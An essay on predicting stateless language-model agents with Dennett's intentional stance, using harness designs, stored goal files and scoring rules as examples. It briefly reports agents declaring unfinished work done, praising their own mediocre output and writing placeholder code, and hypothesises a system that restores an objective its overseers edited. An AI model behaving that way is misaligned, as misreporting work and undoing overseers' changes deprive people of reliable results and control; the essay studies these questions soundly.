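# Intentional-stance prediction of AI systems whose goals are stored in the environment

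## The intentional stance and planners that remember nothing

The intentional stance is a way to predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the idea in 1971 with people, animals and chess computers in mind. The stance fits some current AI systems awkwardly, because the model that chooses each action keeps no memory between steps, and the goal it works toward is stored in files outside the model.

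Suppose a program built around a language model is converting 400 old data files to a new format, and the machine crashes after 230, killing the process. An hour later a fresh copy of the model starts with no trace of the earlier work, reads a task list and a log in the project folder, and converts file 231. Nothing that could have wanted anything was running during that hour, and the new copy had no part in the first 230 conversions, yet it looks as if something still wanted the job done. Engineers design systems to recover this way. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a replacement process fetches the log of the one that failed and resumes from the last recorded event.

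### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. He described three strategies, which he called stances.

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's move from the actual state of its hardware and the laws of nature, tracing electrical energy through the circuits until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but it is hopeless in practice for a whole chess game. The physical stance is useful when something breaks. A player who sees that the computer has no power can predict that no move will come, which the player could not predict from either of the other stances.

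The design stance means predicting a machine's behavior from how it is supposed to work, ignoring what it is made of. A player who had the program's text could predict the computer's move by following the instructions by hand, provided the computer ran without a fault. A design divides a system into parts with functions, and the predictor assumes that each part does its job. The parts can be large or small. One description of a computer might include a module that generates strategies and another that tests their consequences, while a finer description of the same computer includes only transistors and switches.

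A player using the intentional stance also ignores the program's code and asks which move would be best, given the rules and the aim of checkmate. This assumes that the computer is well designed, in addition to the design stance's assumption that it is in working order. Dennett accepted the extra risk because the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict by following the code, whereas any decent player could see that the program would move its queen out of danger.

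Dennett called the choice among the three stances pragmatic and allowed the same person to switch between them, so none is the single correct one. An opponent does best with the intentional stance, an engineer who wants to improve the program needs the design stance, and someone repairing the machine needs the physical stance.

### The procedure, step by step

Ten years later Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the intentional stance as a procedure:

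1. Treat the system as a rational agent. The predictor begins by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate when the evidence requires it.
2. Assign the beliefs the system ought to have, given its place in the world. The working rule is to attribute every truth that bears on the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. A false belief needs a special history, such as a lie from a trusted informant.
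3. Assign the goals it ought to have, given its purpose, together with whatever it believes to be a means to them.
4. Work out what an agent with those beliefs and goals should do, and predict that.

Say a human player attacks the program's queen with a bishop. The program has received the move, so the predictor attributes to it the belief that its queen is under attack. Its purpose is to win, which ordinarily requires keeping the queen. If only one square is safe and no better move exists elsewhere on the board, the predictor expects the queen to move to that square. If six squares are equally safe, the predictor can say little more than that the queen will move. Dennett listed other ways the method can fail. The predictor may be unable to tell what information the machine has, or may play worse than the machine and so misjudge the best move. A flaw in the program can also produce a blunder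 that nobody who assumes good play would foresee.

The second and third steps depend on each other, which gives the predictor a lot of freedom. Dennett observed that when an intentional prediction about a person turns out wrong, people first revise what they took the person to know or want, and only later question the person's rationality. They might decide that the person didn't hear something, or cared more about something else. This is sensible in daily life, but in an experiment, a predictor who could choose a new goal after every surprise could never be proved wrong. A test of the intentional stance therefore has to fix the goal and the beliefs before anyone looks at the behaviour.

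Language models make the second step, attributing beliefs, harder. *True Believers* ties beliefs to experience, and people's beliefs are fairly steady from one hour to the next. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which recommends the intentional stance as a practical tool, warns that the beliefs one can attribute to a language model depend far more on context than those of a human or an animal. Changing a few lines of input can replace them. Models also tend to respond to a description of a situation by playing a role, so an experimenter who alters the text may not know whether the model has a new belief or is only acting as if it does.

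The file converter raises a more basic form of the problem, because Dennett's rule refers to what the system's experience to date has made available, and the fresh copy of the model has no experience. If "the system" includes the log, it has a record of 230 conversions to draw on, but the model alone has nothing until it receives the log as input. How the system is engineered determines what survives the crash, and therefore which beliefs to assign.

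### What survives a call

A language model is a neural network that receives text and produces more text, and one such exchange is a call. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as a function *f* that finds an answer *a* for a prompt *p*, or *a* = *f*(*p*). For a follow-up call *f*(*p′*) to build on the first, *p′* has to contain whatever mattered in *p* and *a*, because no variable inside the model carries it over. Programmers call such a model stateless. A stateless model can still give different answers to the same prompt, because the software usually picks each piece of text partly at random. A stateless planner is a model that produces plans or actions from its present input and carries nothing over from one call to the next.

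The large commercial models work this way. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, its guide for programmers who call Claude directly, a program sends the full conversation again with every request. The programmer can include earlier replies that Claude never wrote. The model receives these in the same way as real ones and has no record of its own to check them against.

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer to store the conversation on their servers, which can make it seem that the model remembers it. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text request as independent and stateless, and the company charges for all the earlier text in a chain of stored responses as new input at every turn. Anthropic is testing a similar feature, in which a stored thread expires five minutes after the last request. In both cases the memory is stored separately from the model, with its own lifetime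 and deletion rules.

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, attributes much of the confusion on this point to people not distinguishing kinds of memory. They hear that a model is stateless and conclude that a product built on it retains nothing, or they see the product recall their name and conclude that the model has learned it. Lin distinguishes information in the model's weights, in the current input, and in storage outside the model. The file converter's information divides as follows.

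| | What it contains | Can a call change it? | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced, and with them the model's general knowledge and habits | No | The same in every copy of the model |
| Context | The input to the current call and the text the model has produced so far | Yes, it grows as the model writes | Gone, except for what the program saved |
| World state | The data files, the task list, the log, any tests | Yes, through commands that the model issues | Still on the disk |

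World state here means everything outside the planner that lasts between calls and that the planner can read or change. The stored goal is the part of the world state that determines what later calls will work toward. It may be explicit, as in the sentence "convert all 400 files", or implicit in a partly ticked checklist or a set of tests that fail until the last file is done.

A planner that remembers nothing of earlier work still starts with dispositions as well as knowledge. Lin stresses that the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, alter the same weights that hold its knowledge. The dispositions of a fresh copy probably include a readiness to continue a half-finished task, though its weights contain no reference to these 400 files. Some of the converter's apparent persistence may therefore come from a general habit in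 the model, with the file specifying only the task. A different model could bring different habits to the same file.

Context is the layer that people most easily mistake for memory, because it works like memory within a single call. A context window is the maximum amount of text that one request can involve, and OpenAI counts input, output and the model's intermediate reasoning toward it. Agents routinely lose context without a crash like the one in the example, because long jobs overflow the window. Anthropic, in a blog post that VentureBeat quoted, described long-running agents as working in separate sessions, where "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Users can also discard context deliberately. In its prompting advice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, Anthropic suggested that users consider opening an empty context window instead of having the model continue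 from a summary of the old one, because it was so good at working out the state of a project from the files.

The line between context and world state is easiest to see in an ordinary operating system. *Quine* (2026) describes a design that runs each agent as a standard process on a Unix-like computer. The contents of the context window sit in the process's own memory, which disappears when the process ends. A process can pass small settings, such as a progress marker, directly to its successor, but only the file system outlasts every process. A planner of this kind keeps nothing itself, but it can write part of the input its successors start from. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, Claude can create, change and delete files that later sessions read.

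### Two descriptions and two questions

When the layers are separated, there are two ways to explain why file 231 comes next. The shorter, intentional description is that the system wants all 400 files in the new format and believes that 230 are done, so it will convert another. A component-level description lists the parts and their connections, and predicts behaviour from what each part does with its input. After a crash, a start-up script launches a new process and puts the task list and the log in the prompt. Given a list with 170 unticked entries and an instruction to continue, the model produces a command to convert the next file. Ordinary code then runs the command and adds a line to the log. The component-level description is close to Dennett's design stance, with the model as one of the functional parts.

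Nobody predicts a model's output by following the arithmetic through billions of weights. To write the component-level description, one has to know how the model usually responds to text like the list, and often the easiest way to guess is to ask what a competent and cooperative reader would do with it. That is an intentional prediction about a single call. Both descriptions may therefore use goals, but they differ on where the goal is and how long it lasts. In the system-level description, the whole system has the goal and keeps it through the crash, while in the component-level description the goal belongs to one call at a time and lasts only while the file is in the model's context.

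A smooth recovery cannot show which description predicts better, because both predict that the system will continue with file 231. Testing them requires a case where their predictions differ. If someone shortens the task list to 300 entries during the hour when nothing is running, an agent that had wanted all 400 conversions, and could see from the log that the list was once longer, would have a reason to restore the missing lines. A planner that acts on whatever the list contains would stop at 300. Switching to another model might also produce different predictions.

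The two descriptions should be compared on effort as well as accuracy. The intentional one fits in a sentence, while the component-level one requires access to the script, the prompt and the log. A description's predictive payoff is the accuracy it gains over the other, or the effort it saves when the two are equally accurate. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an exposition of Dennett for readers concerned with AI safety, emphasises that how well the stance works is objective but always relative to what an observer knows. An engineer who can read every prompt might gain nothing from talk of goals, but a customer who sees only a folder filling with converted files might have no other way to predict what the system will do.

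The other, philosophical question is whether better prediction would settle who or what has the goal. In 1971 Dennett declined to press the point, remarking that the predictions are the same whether one speaks of beliefs and desires or of an information store and goal specifications. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise presents the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. By 1981, however, Dennett was arguing that any system the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives a different argument for attributing beliefs and desires to language agents, which are programs that store their observations and plans as English sentences. It argues that because those sentences have meaning and directly cause what the agent does, they qualify as beliefs and desires on a wide range of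 philosophical theories.

Under these positions, the converter's goal could belong to the model during a call, to the model and the files together, or to the person who wrote the task list. The file alone is a weaker candidate. Dennett held that the information a chess computer uses must be more than stored in it, and gave the example of a man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he cannot read. Nobody could predict the man's actions by assuming that he knows what the encyclopedia says. The task list is much like that encyclopedia for the hour after the crash.

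## How a goal is kept outside the planner

Suppose a company wants to convert a program of 200 modules from JavaScript to TypeScript, a stricter version of the language. An engineer sets up a project folder with an objective file and a checklist that has one line per module. The objective file states in one sentence that all 200 modules should be in TypeScript, with no change in what the program does. A set of 200 tests compares each converted module's output with the original's, so all of them fail at the start. Git stores each saved version of the project with a short message about the change. A language model then converts the modules one at a time, starting each with an empty context. The work stops after module 120, and no model is running.

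### One turn of the cycle

The model cannot touch the folder directly. An ordinary program, which engineers call a harness, sends the model its input, runs the commands that the model writes, and sends back the results. Every result means another call, so converting one module may take dozens of calls. A session is a run of calls that share one context. In the 200-module job each session converts one module, in a cycle of reading, planning, acting and writing. For module 57 the cycle goes like this:

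1. Read the record. The harness opens the session with a fixed prompt, which tells the model to read the objective file, the checklist and the latest Git messages. Their text enters the context, and nothing on the disk changes. If the checklist is missing, the model begins without knowing that 56 modules are done, though it could still find out from the folder and the tests.
2. Choose a task. From the objective and the checklist, the model picks module 57. The choice exists only in the context, so a crash here costs a few seconds of work. A bad choice costs more, because the session may convert a module that an earlier session has already finished.
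3. Act. The old module's code goes in and a new TypeScript file comes out. A crash halfway leaves a partial file that appears nowhere in the checklist, and the next session has to work out what it is.
4. Check. The harness runs the test for module 57 and returns the result, and the model repairs the file until the test passes. Without this step a faulty module can enter the record as finished, and later sessions have no reason to look at it again.
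5. Write back. The model ticks line 57, notes anything that later sessions will need, and saves the folder to Git. If this fails, the converted module exists but its line is still unticked, so the next session may do the work again.
6. End the session. The harness discards the context. Anything that the model worked out and didn't write down goes with it, such as the reason why module 57 needed an odd workaround. If the session never ends, the model has to start module 58 with its context full of old material about module 57.

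If the model saved the ticked checklist before the code in the fifth step, and the session ended between the two saves, the checklist would show a finished module that doesn't exist, and every later session would skip it. Saving the code and the tick in a single Git commit (a saved version) avoids this, because Git stores a commit whole or not at all.

### Two designs from 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness for building whole applications over many sessions. The first session, which Anthropic calls the initializer, has its own prompt and turns a short request, such as one for a copy of the chat program Slack, into files. In notes on a 2026 talk, the conference organiser AI Engineer says the initializer writes a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository, a set-up script, and a flag for each feature that records whether the feature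 passes its tests. ZenML's summary of the design, *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), reports that the list contains over 200 features, all initially marked as not passing.

Every later session is a coding session. The model reads the progress file and the Git history to find out where the project stands, works on one feature, and updates both records. According to another summary, Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, Anthropic wanted to prevent two kinds of failure. Models tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the product half-finished, or they declared a half-built product done. A list of 200 failing features makes the second mistake harder to make, because the list shows how much is missing even to a model with no memory of the project.

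The prompt instructs the coding sessions to change only the flag that records whether a feature passes. The feature list contains both the goal and the progress toward it, and the planner is supposed to write only the progress, but the file is as easy to change as any other. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON files, so keeping the goal fixed depends partly on this tendency.

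A few months earlier, Geoffrey Huntley had described a cruder design in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, naming it after a boy in *The Simpsons*. In its purest form, Ralph is one line of shell script that loops endlessly, sending the same prompt file to a fresh run of the coding agent Claude Code each time. Huntley was using it to build a compiler for a new programming language, CURSED. The prompt directs the model to a folder of specifications, which Huntley had worked out beforehand in conversation with a model, and to `fix_plan.md`, a prioritised list of unfinished work. The model has to choose the most important item, implement it, run the relevant tests, update the list, and commit it with the code. The prompt stays the same for long stretches, so the fiftieth run differs from the first mainly because the folder has changed.

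Huntley allows only one item per pass because results get worse as the context window fills. Several other instructions in the prompt make up for the missing memory. The model has to search the code before assuming that something doesn't exist, because a common failure was that it missed existing code and wrote a second version. It also has to write down why each test matters. If the test fails in a later pass, the model must decide whether to fix the code, change the test or delete it, without the original reasoning in its context.

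The task list in Ralph is disposable. Huntley deleted it several times while building CURSED, then ran the loop with a different prompt that told the model to compare the source code with the specifications and write a new list. This works because the specifications and the code together imply most of what belongs on the list. An error in the specifications did more harm. About a month into the project, Huntley noticed that one of them defined the same keyword twice for conflicting purposes, which had caused the loop to waste a lot of time. These are one developer's recollections of one project, but they fit the design, because a new list is derived from the specifications and would repeat their mistakes.

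Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* plugin for Claude Code copies Huntley's technique, but each pass of Huntley's loop starts with an empty context. The plugin intercepts the end of a session and feeds the prompt in again, so the old context apparently remains.

### How harnesses changed in 2026

The engineer Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that anyone could build a working version of this pattern in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file. In Osmani's view, most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes the pattern recoverable, secure and easy to observe at scale. The 2026 changes also altered who writes the stored goal and how often the planner has to start over.

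In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran divides the work among three agents that communicate through files. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator clicks through the running product and grades it. Before each stretch of work, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what will count as done. One agreement had 27 criteria. Rajasekaran separated the evaluator from the generator because agents tended to praise their own mediocre work. The evaluator still needed several rounds of tuning, since early versions found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work.

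In this design, a model writes most of the stored goal. The planner turned a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games into a specification with 16 features. Some of them, such as music and shareable links, were not in the request, although Rajasekaran had told the planner to be ambitious.

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) had already proposed a similar division for safety reasons, with separate systems to generate plans, evaluate them and carry them out. People would choose among the plans, so no single system would need a long-term goal of its own.

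Rajasekaran also removed parts of the older harness. The 2025 version had cleared the context between sessions because Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work early when it approached what it believed to be its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the new harness ran as one continuous session and summarised older text as the context filled. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also stopped dividing the work into stretches. Rajasekaran kept the planner; without it, the generator started building straight from the request and produced an application with fewer features.

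Crashes remain a problem even with fewer planned resets. In the first version of Managed Agents, Anthropic ran the harness, the working files and the session log in one container, a sealed-off software environment, and lost the session whenever the container failed. The later version stores the log separately, and the harness adds events to it as they happen. This protects against failures at the write-back step. In the 200-module job, the model has to decide what later sessions will need to know, but an automatic log also keeps what the model didn't think worth noting. A person or program must still choose which parts of a long log to give the next session.

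By July, Anthropic had also removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, for its more advanced models, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) compared a harness that prescribed a workflow with one that offered little more than a command line and an optional memory file. Both passed every ordinary task, and the minimal one cost 13 to 17% less. Each of the 64 runs had a limit of 20 turns, so the result may not apply to work that lasts for days.

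Keeping a fuller record can still help. *StateHarness* (Zhang, 2026) had an agent write down its current problem, findings and unfinished work, and reminded it to keep these notes up to date. On one benchmark, the agent completed 35.3% of the chains of linked programming tasks, up from 29.4%. On another, it fixed more bugs but also broke more things that had worked before. The harness also searched for code that a change might affect, among other things, so the notes may account for only part of the improvement.

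In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Wang (2026) varied the harness components separately, in 176 settings with four models. For the stronger models, a planning component saved money but barely changed accuracy, and it affected behaviour mainly by changing where a run stopped. Wang also let the models request text that the harness had cut from the context, but their accuracy did not improve. The models rarely asked for this text, and a record that the planner never opens is much like Dennett's unreadable encyclopedia.

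### What a trail can store

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, worked out mathematically how an environment can stand in for memory. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. At each time *t* the learner receives an observation *O*ₜ. An observation *o* is an artifact if seeing it guarantees that the learner saw some different observation *o′* at an earlier time *t′*:

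P(*O*ₜ′ = *o′* | *O*ₜ = *o*) = 1

Their example is a reader who marks a place by folding the corner of a page. Anyone who finds the page folded can be sure they have seen it unfolded before. A ticked line in the checklist would also qualify if the model ticks a line only after seeing the test pass and the earlier sessions count as the same learner's past. If sessions sometimes tick lines without testing, the probability falls below 1 and the definition no longer applies.

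Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns a history *H*, the sequence of what the learner has observed and done. If *H* contains *m* observations, with *m* greater than 1, and at least one of them is an artifact, then a shorter sequence *H′* with *m* − 1 observations exists such that

I(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*) = I(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H′*)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The shorter history predicts the next observation exactly as well as the full one, so the learner can forget an observation. If several artifacts point to different past observations, the learner can forget more.

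Martin and colleagues ran their experiments on a grid of 13 by 13 cells, with a reward for reaching one cell. The learner received a small image of its surroundings, in which each cell had its own faint pattern of noise. In one version, the image also showed the shortest path to the rewarded cell. The simplest learners scored each move with a weighted sum of pixels, and the researchers measured memory by the number of weights. Over 30 runs, learners with 16 weights per move and a visible path collected more reward than learners with 64 weights per move and no visible path.

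That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because without a path, no learner of this type with fewer than 256 weights could reach the goal. The number of weights also determined how much of the image the learner saw, so memory and visual input varied together. A more informative result is that learners with 256 weights and a randomly wandering path did at least as well as learners with 400 weights and no path, so the benefit can't come only from following directions to the goal. In a further experiment, the learner left a fading trail as it moved. This reduced the memory the learner needed, even though it received no reward for leaving or following the trail.

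A trail of this kind stores information about the past, and the experimenters' shortest path also supplied a route, but neither stored the goal. Reward had trained the learner to seek a particular cell, and that tendency was stored in its weights. In the 200-module job, the 120 ticked lines fit the idea of an artifact because they record past events. The 80 unticked lines don't, and a planner needs some reason to treat them as work to do.

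### Where the goal is after module 120

No single file contains the whole goal of the stopped job.

| Part | After module 120 | If someone deleted it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective file | One sentence asking for all 200 modules, with unchanged behaviour | A planner could guess most of it from the checklist and the tests |
| Checklist | 120 lines ticked, 80 unticked | A planner could rebuild it by comparing the folder with the objective |
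| Tests | 120 pass, 80 fail | A planner could write new ones, perhaps with a looser idea of "unchanged" |
| Finished work and version history | 120 TypeScript modules, each with its commit | Later sessions would lose the code and the example it sets |
| Model weights | A general tendency to treat records like these as work to continue | Nothing in the folder could replace it |

The first four parts overlap, so a planner can repair one from the others, but they can also disagree. For example, a module that returns the right answers for the tested inputs and fails on all others would pass the tests but violate the objective.

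Whoever writes the tests and grading criteria also writes part of the goal, perhaps without meaning to. When Rajasekaran's criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", the generator's designs began to look alike in a way that Rajasekaran had not anticipated. Finished work probably steers later sessions too. A fresh model that opens a few of the 120 converted modules will tend to copy their style, even if the objective file doesn't mention style.

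Besides a readiness to continue unfinished work, the weights contain habits that can conflict with the record. Huntley found that Claude tended to write placeholder code that compiled but did little. The prompt forbade this in capital letters, but early in a project the model sometimes did it anyway. An instruction can also supply some of the persistence a model lacks. In its 2025 prompting advice, Anthropic suggested telling the model to be as persistent as possible and never to stop a task early because its context was running out.

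Some of Ralph's persistence is in the shell script, which contains no information about compilers or programming languages. The script starts a new session whenever the last one ends, and would keep doing so after every item on the list was finished, until somebody stopped it.

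## How the competing predictions are made and scored

After module 120, the folder for the 200-module job contains 80 failing tests, and no model is running. Three people predict what will happen next, each using a different description of the system.

One person uses the goal-keeping hypothesis, which predicts that the whole system pursues a fixed goal and acts to preserve or restore it. The goal comes from the original objective file, which covers all 200 modules. A second uses the record-following hypothesis, which predicts that the planner carries out whatever the current record specifies and has no goal of preserving or restoring earlier versions. The third uses a component-level description made up of the harness code, the prompt, and figures on how the model usually responds to similar input. The harness code opens a new session as long as any test fails and stops when all tests pass.

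Suppose somebody edits the files during the pause, limiting the objective to modules 1 to 150 and removing the last 50 lines of the checklist. In one version of the edit, the person also deletes the last 50 tests, while in the other the tests stay the same. Either way, the person commits the change to Git, so the original objective is still in the project's history.

| | Goal-keeping | Record-following | Component-level |
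|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed work | Converts module 121, then the rest up to 200 | The same | The same |
| Interruption | Resumes with module 121 | Resumes with module 121 | Resumes with module 121 if something restarts the harness |
| Takeover by another model | Continues to 200 and corrects any drift from the objective | Continues to 200 as the record asks | Continues to 200, with the new model's habits in coding style and checking |
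| Objective edited, checklist and tests changed to match | Finds the old objective in Git and restores it, or converts all 200 anyway | Stops after module 150 | Stops after module 150, when no test fails |
| Objective and checklist edited, tests unchanged | Restores the old objective, with the 50 extra tests as a further clue | Probably stops converting after module 150, though the record now conflicts | Converts up to 150, then the harness keeps opening sessions with nothing to do |

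The predictions are identical for undisturbed work and nearly identical for an interruption. Even the goal-keeping hypothesis doesn't predict that the system will restart itself, because an agent can't act while none of its parts is running. For a takeover, the predictions differ mainly in details. Only an edit clearly separates the goal-keeping hypothesis from the other two descriptions. After the matching edit, the system would have 30 sessions, from module 121 to module 150, in which to undo the change.

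The last row predicts that the harness will open one session after another, which neither hypothesis about goals would suggest. The fixed prompt directs the model to the objective, the checklist and the latest Git messages, and none of these now lists modules 151 to 200 as work to do. But the harness keeps opening sessions because the 50 old tests still fail. Someone using the component-level description can work this out from two lines of code.

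As with any test of the intentional stance, the predictor has to name the goal before the edit. Otherwise, if the system stops at 150, someone who predicted a restoration might reply that it really wanted to please whoever owns the files. That may be true, but it is a different hypothesis, and for this job it makes almost the same predictions as record-following.

### Why 120 finished modules don't settle it

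The objective file never changed during the first 120 sessions, so those sessions can't show what the system does when the file changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for agents that pick the best action according to their own model of the world. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The paper constructs two models that the AI might have learned. In both, treatment 1 gives a good outcome in 60% of patients and treatment 0 in 40%, and the blood pressure statistics are also identical.

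Then the patients start taking another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value. In one of the models, treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. An observer couldn't know which treatment the AI would now choose, however long they had watched it before the new drug arrived.

An observer can sometimes rule out an action from past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for this, which is easier to meet when the intervention sets a variable to a value that was already common in the data. Their theorem is about what an agent believes, but the same lesson applies to the 200-module job, where the uncertainty is about the goal. Every session of the job started with an empty context, so the history contains 120 small interruptions, enough for a predictor to be fairly confident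 about the next one, but no edits to the objective.

### Record-following is also an intentional description

The record-following and goal-keeping hypotheses both use Dennett's procedure for predicting behavior from beliefs and goals, but they differ in which system they treat as an agent, and for how long. Under the record-following hypothesis, the agent is the planner alone, with the beliefs that its context supports and the goal of doing what the record asks. Under the goal-keeping hypothesis, the agent is the planner and the files together, with a goal that lasts for the whole job. Better predictions from record-following would therefore not count against the intentional stance. Only a comparison with the component-level description tests the stance itself.

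A mechanistic description and a goal-based description need not be rivals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat them as two explanations of the same behaviour, and prove that every system has some goal interpretation, though it may be trivial. The fact that somebody can describe the job in terms of a goal therefore doesn't favour either description. However, the probabilities that people derive from each description can compete.

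### A score for each prediction

A convenient way to compare the three predictors is the logarithmic score. The forecasting site Metaculus also uses it, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The predictor gives a probability to every possible outcome and receives the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Over *n* cases the score is the average:

score = (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

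Here *p*₁ is the probability that the predictor gave to what happened in case 1, and so on. A predictor who was certain and right every time scores 0, and all other scores are negative.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if predictors can expect their best score only by giving the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic score has this property. Someone who thinks an outcome is 70% likely expects to score −0.61 by saying so and −0.76 by claiming 90%. A simpler rule, which awards the probability given to the outcome that occurs, would encourage exaggeration, because the same person would expect to score 0.58 by saying 70% and 0.66 by claiming 90%. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives zero probability to an outcome that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it.

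The next table gives a worked example with one interruption and one edit, using the version of the edit in which the tests change to match. All the numbers and outcomes are invented.

| | Goal-keeping | Record-following | Component-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After the interruption** | | | |
| Resumes with module 121 (happened) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Redoes or rechecks finished modules first | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
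| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Score | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| **After the edit** | | | |
| Stops after module 150 (happened) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Restores the objective or converts all 200 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Score | −2.30 | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| **Average score** | **−1.26** | **−0.16** | **−0.16** |

The edit accounts for nearly all of the gap between goal-keeping and the other two. If the system had restored the objective instead, the averages would have been −0.29 for goal-keeping, −1.58 for record-following and −1.32 for the component-level description. In the actual table, record-following and the component-level description tie to two decimal places. The advantage of record-following for prediction would then be that it takes less effort, since its user has to read the current files but not the harness code.

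The result of one edit is weak evidence about which prediction is better, because an outcome correctly given a 10% probability still happens one time in ten. But this job is easy to repeat. An experimenter can copy the folder as it stood after module 120, make the same edit in 50 copies, and start the harness in each.

Averages can also hide an important failure. Suppose the test set contained 99 undisturbed sessions, on which all three predictors did equally well, and one edit. The gap of 2.14 between goal-keeping and record-following on the edit would shrink to an average of 0.02. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of situations, because some are easier to predict than others. It makes sense to report interruptions, takeovers and edits separately.

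All three people have to use the same list of outcomes, agreed in advance, because its level of detail could favor one of them. Dennett observed that the intentional stance is bad at predicting which trades a stockbroker will make, or the exact words of a politician's speech, but good at slightly vaguer predictions, such as that the politician will side with the unions. If the outcomes were the exact commands that the model issues, the person with detailed figures on its past responses would have a large advantage. If they were only "the job gets done" and "the job doesn't get done", that advantage might disappear.

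### The same information and a similar effort

In *True Believers*, Dennett imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle. Both hear Mrs Gardner take a phone call from someone who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among many other things, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away and avoid a crash.

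Dennett used the story to argue that the Martian would miss real patterns in human behaviour. The Martian has far more information than the human and does far more work, so a tie between their predictions counts strongly in favour of the human's method. If the Martian had won, nobody could tell whether it won because of physics or the extra data.

For the 200-module job, each person should get the edited folder with its Git history, the harness code, the prompt, and the same sample of earlier sessions. Otherwise, the person using the goal-keeping hypothesis might fail to predict the endless empty sessions only because they hadn't seen the code. A rational-agent description can take into account that sessions open while tests fail, just as a prediction about a person can take into account that their alarm rings at seven.

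The predictors' effort also needs a limit. Without one, the component-level predictor could copy the edited folder, run the real system a thousand times and report how often each outcome occurred. This would probably beat any description, but the other two predictors could do it just as well, so it would not help compare the descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, recommend observing systems in realistic simulations as an alternative to measuring their goals. That may be good advice for someone who only needs to know what will happen. To compare descriptions, though, the organisers should give everyone the same amount of time and either ban trial runs with the edited files or allow everyone the same number.

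### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better the assumption of a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. For behaviour π and a goal *U*, which assigns a value to each result, the formula is

MEG(π) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( ln *m*(*D* | what the system observes) − ln(1/*k*) ) ]

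The sum covers each decision *D*, *k* is the number of options in that decision, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The letter *m* is a model of how something pursuing *U* would behave. MacDermott and colleagues consider every attainable level of success, to avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes only the goal and the level of competence. The maximum selects the one of these models that best predicts the actual behaviour.

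Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best model is a mouse that also succeeds 80% of the time, and its average log probability is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess between two directions scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would get 0, and one that always reached the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also get 0.69, because MEG measures how well a goal explains behaviour, whether the system seeks or avoids the result.

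MEG is weak for the present purpose because its baseline is random choice. The mouse can also be described by a mechanical rule that mentions no goal: "if the cheese is on the left, the mouse goes left with probability 0.8; if it is on the right, the mouse goes right with probability 0.8." This rule also scores −0.50, so the goal-based prediction beats random choice by 0.19 but does not beat the rule.

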